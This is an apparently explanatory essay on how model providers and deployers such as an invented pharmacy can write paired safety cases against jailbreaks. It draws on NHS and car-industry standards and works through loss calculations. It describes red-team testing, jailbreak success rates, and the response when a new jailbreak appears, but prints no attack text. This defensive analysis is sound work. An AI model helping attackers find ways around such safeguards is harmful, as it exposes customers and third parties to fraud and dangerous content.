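For example, the pharmacy might claim that its assistant never sends one customer's medicine to another. It argues that the ordering software fills in the address from the customer's account, so a jailbroken model can't change the address. Its evidence is a code review and 2,000 test orders. It assumes that customers don't share accounts. If a family shares one, the claim is false for that family, even though the evidence is still accurate.

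Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". AISI likewise defines a safety case as an argument about a particular training or deployment context. A safety case must name its setting because the same weakness does far more harm in the pharmacy than in the engineering firm. A provider writing a safety case for a bare model must therefore assume something about how customers will use it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes direct claims of safety from claims that safety holds only under specific constraints. A provider with thousands of customers can honestly make only the second kind.

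DeepMind also distinguishes an inability case, which argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, from a case that relies on safeguards to stop people from using an ability the model has. Once a jailbreak has produced the dangerous answer, the provider can no longer make an inability case. The pharmacy sometimes still can, because if it removes the ordering tool, the assistant can't dispatch medicine even when jailbroken.

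### Paired cases in English health care

England already divides this work between the maker of health software and the organisation that uses it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two standards that date from 2009. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer manages the clinical risks of its product, keeps safety documentation and appoints a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, the hospital or other care provider does the same for its own use of the product. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that one safety case from the manufacturer can serve every customer, but each organisation that uses the product has to make its own assessment, even if a neighbouring hospital has already assessed the same product.

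The manufacturer's report connects the two cases. It lists the risks the manufacturer found, the protections it built in, and the "transferred" controls that the deployer has to carry out. For example, a company that sells prescribing software might transfer the job of keeping allergy records complete, because only the hospital can do it. *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, an NHS guide for deployers, says they have a right to request the report.

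NHS England says that care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind care bodies and their software suppliers.

It is unclear how well the standards cover jailbreaks. NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately address the risks of AI. Its consultation on a revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that one question was whether the standards should include specific cybersecurity requirements. A careful manufacturer would list jailbreaks among its hazards anyway, since a manipulated assistant can harm a patient as badly as a software bug can.

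### Car parts made for an unknown car

A model provider resembles a maker of car parts more than a maker of hospital software, because it doesn't know what product its customer will build. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, calls a part developed without that knowledge a safety element out of context. A typical example is a microcontroller, a small computer chip that could be used in the steering of one car and the brakes of another.

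ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains the procedure in its *Best Practice Guideline*. The supplier assumes which safety requirements a car maker will have, develops the part to meet them and writes a safety case for the part. It gives the customer a safety manual containing the assumed requirements and the "assumptions of use", conditions the customer has to fulfil. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a car, must check that the assumed requirements match its own and that it meets the conditions. If either check fails, the part is unsuitable or the integrator has to add protections. ZVEI warns that customers easily overlook this work. Chip makers put the duty in writing. For example, Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that the assumptions "shall be verified and fulfilled by the System Integrator".

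In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues treat each promise as a contract that pairs a guarantee with the assumptions it needs. Strong contracts hold in every use the supplier intends, while weak ones hold only in some. A model provider could use a strong contract to require every customer to stop outsiders from writing the opening of the model's reply, and weak contracts to promise one success rate for products that only chat and a higher one for products with tools. Šljivo and colleagues also found that the standard specifies what information integrators need but gives no guidance on systematically checking the assumptions.

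ZVEI says that car software doesn't fail with a certain probability, because a fault either breaks a safety requirement or doesn't. If it does, the developer must add a protection. But a language model that resists a jailbreak 98 times in 100 fits neither category, so its provider has to promise a rate. That rate can get worse without any change to the model if attackers find a better technique.

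### Safety cases written for AI

The most detailed published example for jailbreaks comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A hypothetical developer argues that its safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm below a threshold. The attacker it has in mind is a novice with less than $30,000. A red team, meaning people whom the developer pays to attack its own system, tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. It then works out how much the delay would help:

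chance of success after (r ÷ Q + E) days with safeguards = chance of success after (r ÷ Q) days without them

Here r is the number of harmful requests the novice needs answered, Q is how many the novice would make per day if nothing blocked them, and E is the time spent getting past the safeguards. A novice who needs 200 answers and could get 10 a day from an unprotected model would need 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. To estimate the yearly risk, the developer multiplies the average chance of success by the number of attempts a year and the damage each success would do. If few people would persist for 50 days, the safeguards remove most of the risk.

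The developer also promises to correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need weeks or months to use what they learn. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say the approach doesn't yet work for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

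This case covers a developer that offers an assistant through its own interface, and it would need changes for a deployer's product. Two of its safeguards are identity checks and account bans. The pharmacy holds the account with the provider, so a ban over one customer's attack would cut off every customer, while the attacker could move to another product. The provider would have to require the pharmacy to identify and suspend its own users. The developer also argues that nobody outside the company is likely to remove its safeguards. That holds for ordinary users, but a deployer that fine-tunes the model can weaken its refusals by accident.

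Other work says less about deployers. AISI, whose staff helped to write the example above, has concentrated on arguments about loss of control of more advanced models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes placing safety cases for components inside a larger case for the application as typical practice in safety engineering. A deployer needs that structure. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing deployers. It proposes a single balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument for the whole system, including the setting in which people use it. A deployer could adopt that approach, but it would still have to work out how to argue about a model whose tests it can't see.

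Zhou and colleagues directly address customers of hosted models, though their paper is a research survey, not a safety case. One of their security goals is that the service should behave like the model the customer contracted for, within a small tolerance. They compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers this from the customer's side. A pharmacy relying on a provider's tests needs assurance that the host is running the tested model, because the tests are useless if it is running something else.

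### A two-part case for the pharmacy's assistant

None of these works appears to include a worked case for a business that builds on another company's model, so this example uses the earlier invented figures to provide one. The assistant receives 36,500 hostile conversations a year, each with one jailbreak attempt. A successful attempt costs $500 on average if the assistant has the ordering tool and $5 if it doesn't. The provider has repaired the known pattern, and the pharmacy has decided it can accept an expected loss of up to $5,000 a year.

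| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The known pattern succeeds in at most 0.02% of attempts | Provider | 15,000 attempts without a success |
| No other published pattern succeeds more often | Provider | The same test for each published kind of attack |
| Customers receive the model and classifiers that the provider tested | Provider | Version records and an outside audit |
| The pharmacy meets the conditions of use | Pharmacy | Tests of its own software |
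| There are at most 36,500 hostile attempts a year | Pharmacy | A sample of past conversations |
| A successful attempt costs $500 on average | Pharmacy | Order limits and past losses |
| The expected loss is below $5,000 a year | Pharmacy | The claims above |
| No controlled medicine leaves without a pharmacist's approval | Pharmacy | Tests of the ordering software |

As a rule of thumb, if every attempt in a test fails, the test supports an upper limit on the success rate of about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a limit of 0.02 per cent requires 15,000 attempts. A pharmacy could hardly run that many for every published technique, and its contract may forbid it from trying, so this evidence has to come from the provider.

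The conditions of use might be that the pharmacy:

- stops customers from writing the opening of the model's reply
- ends conversations after 30 messages, because the provider tested nothing longer
- makes customers log in, and suspends accounts after five suspicious requests
- doesn't fine-tune the model without a new test.

The pharmacy can meet all of these conditions and check that it has. A condition such as "the customer must prevent jailbreaks" would be useless, because it would leave the pharmacy to establish the provider's whole claim itself. The provider should also say what happens when a condition is not met. For example, if a pharmacy wants to allow longer conversations and knows that the rate in them is 3 per cent, it can decide what else it would have to change.

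With these claims in place, the expected loss is 36,500 × 0.0002 × $500, or $3,650 a year. The pharmacy can also work out in advance how bad the rate may get before it has to act:

highest acceptable rate = yearly limit ÷ (hostile attempts × average harm)

This is 5,000 ÷ (36,500 × 500), or about 0.027 per cent, with the ordering tool and about 2.7 per cent without it.

The $5,000 limit is the weakest number here because the pharmacy chooses it, while the harm may fall on people who had no say in it, such as the sister who took her brother's painkiller. The pharmacy should count harm to outsiders in full and set the limit before it sees the provider's figures. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a limit the product already meets. Some harms shouldn't be averaged at all, so the pharmacy makes a separate claim about controlled medicines. That claim depends on the ordering software and the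 pharmacist, and would remain true even if every jailbreak worked.

### When someone finds a new pattern

Suppose a researcher reports a new technique to the provider, which confirms that it works on 2 per cent of attempts.

1. The provider's claim that no other pattern does better than 0.02 per cent is now false. The provider withdraws it and tells customers the new rate, the kind of harm and the conditions under which it tested, while keeping the technique to itself. Its claim about the old pattern still stands.
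2. The pharmacy's claim about its yearly loss fails too, because it relied on the provider's. At 2 per cent the expected loss is $365,000. Its claims about traffic, harm per success and controlled medicines are unaffected.
3. The pharmacy switches off ordering the same day. With 100 hostile conversations a day, it could expect two successes and a $1,000 loss daily if attackers already had the technique. Its limit leaves $1,350 to spare for the whole year, which is less than a day and a half.
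4. The chat can stay open, because 2 per cent is below the 2.7 per cent that the pharmacy can accept without the tool. At $10 a day, it can wait for a proper repair.
5. The provider retrains its classifier and tests both patterns again, since a change that blocks one technique may weaken the defence against another. It reports that the new pattern now succeeds in at most 0.1 per cent of attempts.
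6. That is still too often for the pharmacy, which would lose about $18,250 a year. It limits the value of each order, which cuts the average harm to $100 and the expected loss to $3,650. It updates its case and turns ordering back on.

The engineering firm records the new rate and changes nothing else. Its staff make about 37 hostile attempts a year, so at a 2 per cent success rate it still expects less than one success a year, and its model can only produce text.

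If the new technique elicits content that is dangerous in itself, such as weapon instructions, the deployer should close the chat. Closing one product does little to prevent that kind of harm, so the provider should also block the technique for all its customers at once, or suspend the service if it can't.

The pharmacy cannot use the one-month correction period from Clymer and colleagues' example, because a fraudulent order takes a minute, while a novice trying to cause a catastrophe may need months. The provider therefore has to warn the pharmacy much sooner than its own safety case would require. If the provider can't immediately measure how often the jailbreak works, it should say so, and the pharmacy should assume that every attempt works until it hears otherwise.

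The pharmacy might also be the first to notice, for example through a run of strange orders. It should then switch off ordering and tell the provider, since other customers may have the same problem. Under DCB0129, manufacturers should update their risk assessments after customers report incidents, and model providers could do the same.

The outcome is different if the attack works only in conversations of 80 messages and the pharmacy had removed its 30-message limit. The provider's claim is still true, but the pharmacy falsely claimed to meet the conditions, so it has to restore the limit. If the provider never mentioned conversation length, it has to correct its claim, which was broader than its tests supported. Writing the conditions down beforehand makes this kind of dispute much easier to settle.

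### Secret evidence

The pharmacy would have to trust most of the provider's claims. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, complain that AI companies reveal too little about their testing for outsiders to verify their safety claims. Zhou and colleagues write that customers need a provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. With a closed model, the customer also has no published version to compare with the one the host serves.

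The provider can make its evidence useful without publishing its attacks. It can publish the number of attempts, the dates, the model version, the system prompt and the method of judging success, and let an independent assessor inspect the rest. Kierans and colleagues describe a somewhat similar arrangement in aviation, where makers of aircraft software must document its development so that authorities can audit it. The assessor should be able to tell customers that a claim has failed, because a confidential complaint would not help the pharmacy.

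A provider may still prefer not to create a record that a claimant could later use. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces the liability of responsible companies, citing research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said this about the nuclear industry. This is encouraging for a company that acts on what it finds, but offers little to one that expects to leave problems unfixed. A customer should wonder about a provider that refuses any outside inspection.

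The pharmacy can also run a cruder check itself by sending the model the same set of borderline but harmless questions every week and looking for sudden changes in the answers. A change would be a reason to ask whether the provider had replaced the model the pharmacy tested, though it would not show that the model had become less safe.

### Attacks nobody tried

Fifteen thousand failed attempts with one technique show almost nothing about a different technique. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts accounts for chance in sampling but not for attackers devising new methods. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* has the same limit, because it tests only known kinds of attack, and not every variant of each.

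This is probably the most serious objection to the provider's half of the case, and better testing only partly answers it. Clymer and colleagues would have the red team keep working for as long as the model is in use, searching social media and even buying jailbreaks on black markets. Their hypothetical testers are more skilled than the expected attackers, earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company. Apart from routine patches, the developer doesn't train on their attempts, because the model could learn to resist only those testers. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret partly for a similar reason. These measures make the provider more likely to find a new pattern before an attacker uses it, but they can't show that no such pattern exists.

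The pharmacy can do more about this than the provider, because it can avoid relying on the provider's rate for the most serious harms. The pharmacist's approval protects customers even from jailbreak techniques that nobody has invented yet. The rate then supports only the claims about smaller, financial losses that the pharmacy can recover from.

A low jailbreak success rate can also be misleading. MLCommons points out that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, so the provider should report how many harmless requests the model refuses along with that rate. Otherwise a pharmacy might choose a model that resists every jailbreak but refuses to discuss medicines.

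### Uses the provider did not foresee

A provider cannot write conditions for every product that customers might build. The car industry's method allows for this because the supplier states its assumptions and the integrator checks them against the actual car. If a customer uses a chat model to control a greenhouse, and the provider tested only conversations, the provider's safety claim doesn't cover that use. The customer has to test that use, add protections or choose another model.

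The method works less well for general models than for chips because a model has many abilities that a given deployer doesn't need. ISO 26262 accepts unneeded functions in a bought part if the integrator can ensure that they stay deactivated, for example by checking that its software never calls them. The pharmacy doesn't need a model that can write malicious software, but it cannot switch that ability off, and a topic filter only makes the ability harder for the pharmacy's customers to reach. The provider therefore has to remain responsible for dangerous abilities unrelated to the deployer's product.

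A provider could also abuse the method by declaring a narrow set of tested uses while advertising the model for everything. Customers can check for this before they buy by comparing the sales page with the safety manual. If the sales page recommends the model for health care and the manual covers only office work, the provider has made no safety claim about using the model in health care.

### Deployers that cannot write a case

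England's experience suggests that many deployers won't write their safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 and learned of 14,747 deployments of digital tools. The shares below come from slightly different sets of replies, so they add up to a little more than 100 per cent.

| Documented safety case | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
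| Both manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

A tool without documents isn't necessarily dangerous, and some hospitals kept poor records of what they had. But hospitals have years of experience with these standards and have clinical safety officers, who typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. A three-person pharmacy has neither the experience nor the officers. Some hospitals still didn't ask suppliers for the manufacturer's safety case. Oskrochi and colleagues also know of organisations that barely changed a template or adopted another organisation's entire case.

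More resources don't guarantee a better safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI developers' safety cases with traditional ones and cites Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, in which 14 people died. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

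The pharmacy's case can be short, however. It has to cover who can use the assistant, the worst order the assistant could place, who checks orders and how fast someone can switch ordering off. The engineering firm could cover these points in a paragraph. A provider could supply a form with its own tested rates filled in and a calculator for the expected loss, and a pharmacists' association could add typical figures for hostile traffic. Oskrochi and colleagues want something similar for hospitals, with a central database of manufacturers' cases and a way for hospitals to share assessments and warn one another about incidents. The form should leave blank whatever differs between pharmacies, so that nobody can complete it by copying.

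A pharmacy can also buy a finished assistant from a specialist firm, which can write most of the safety case once for hundreds of customers. The pharmacy would still have to confirm that it meets the firm's conditions, for example that a pharmacist reads the orders before approving them. Thirteen of the organisations that replied to Oskrochi and colleagues had both safety cases for every tool they used, including one with 50 tools, so the work is manageable for some. A pharmacy that can't describe the worst its assistant might do, even with a form to help, should leave the ordering tool disconnected.
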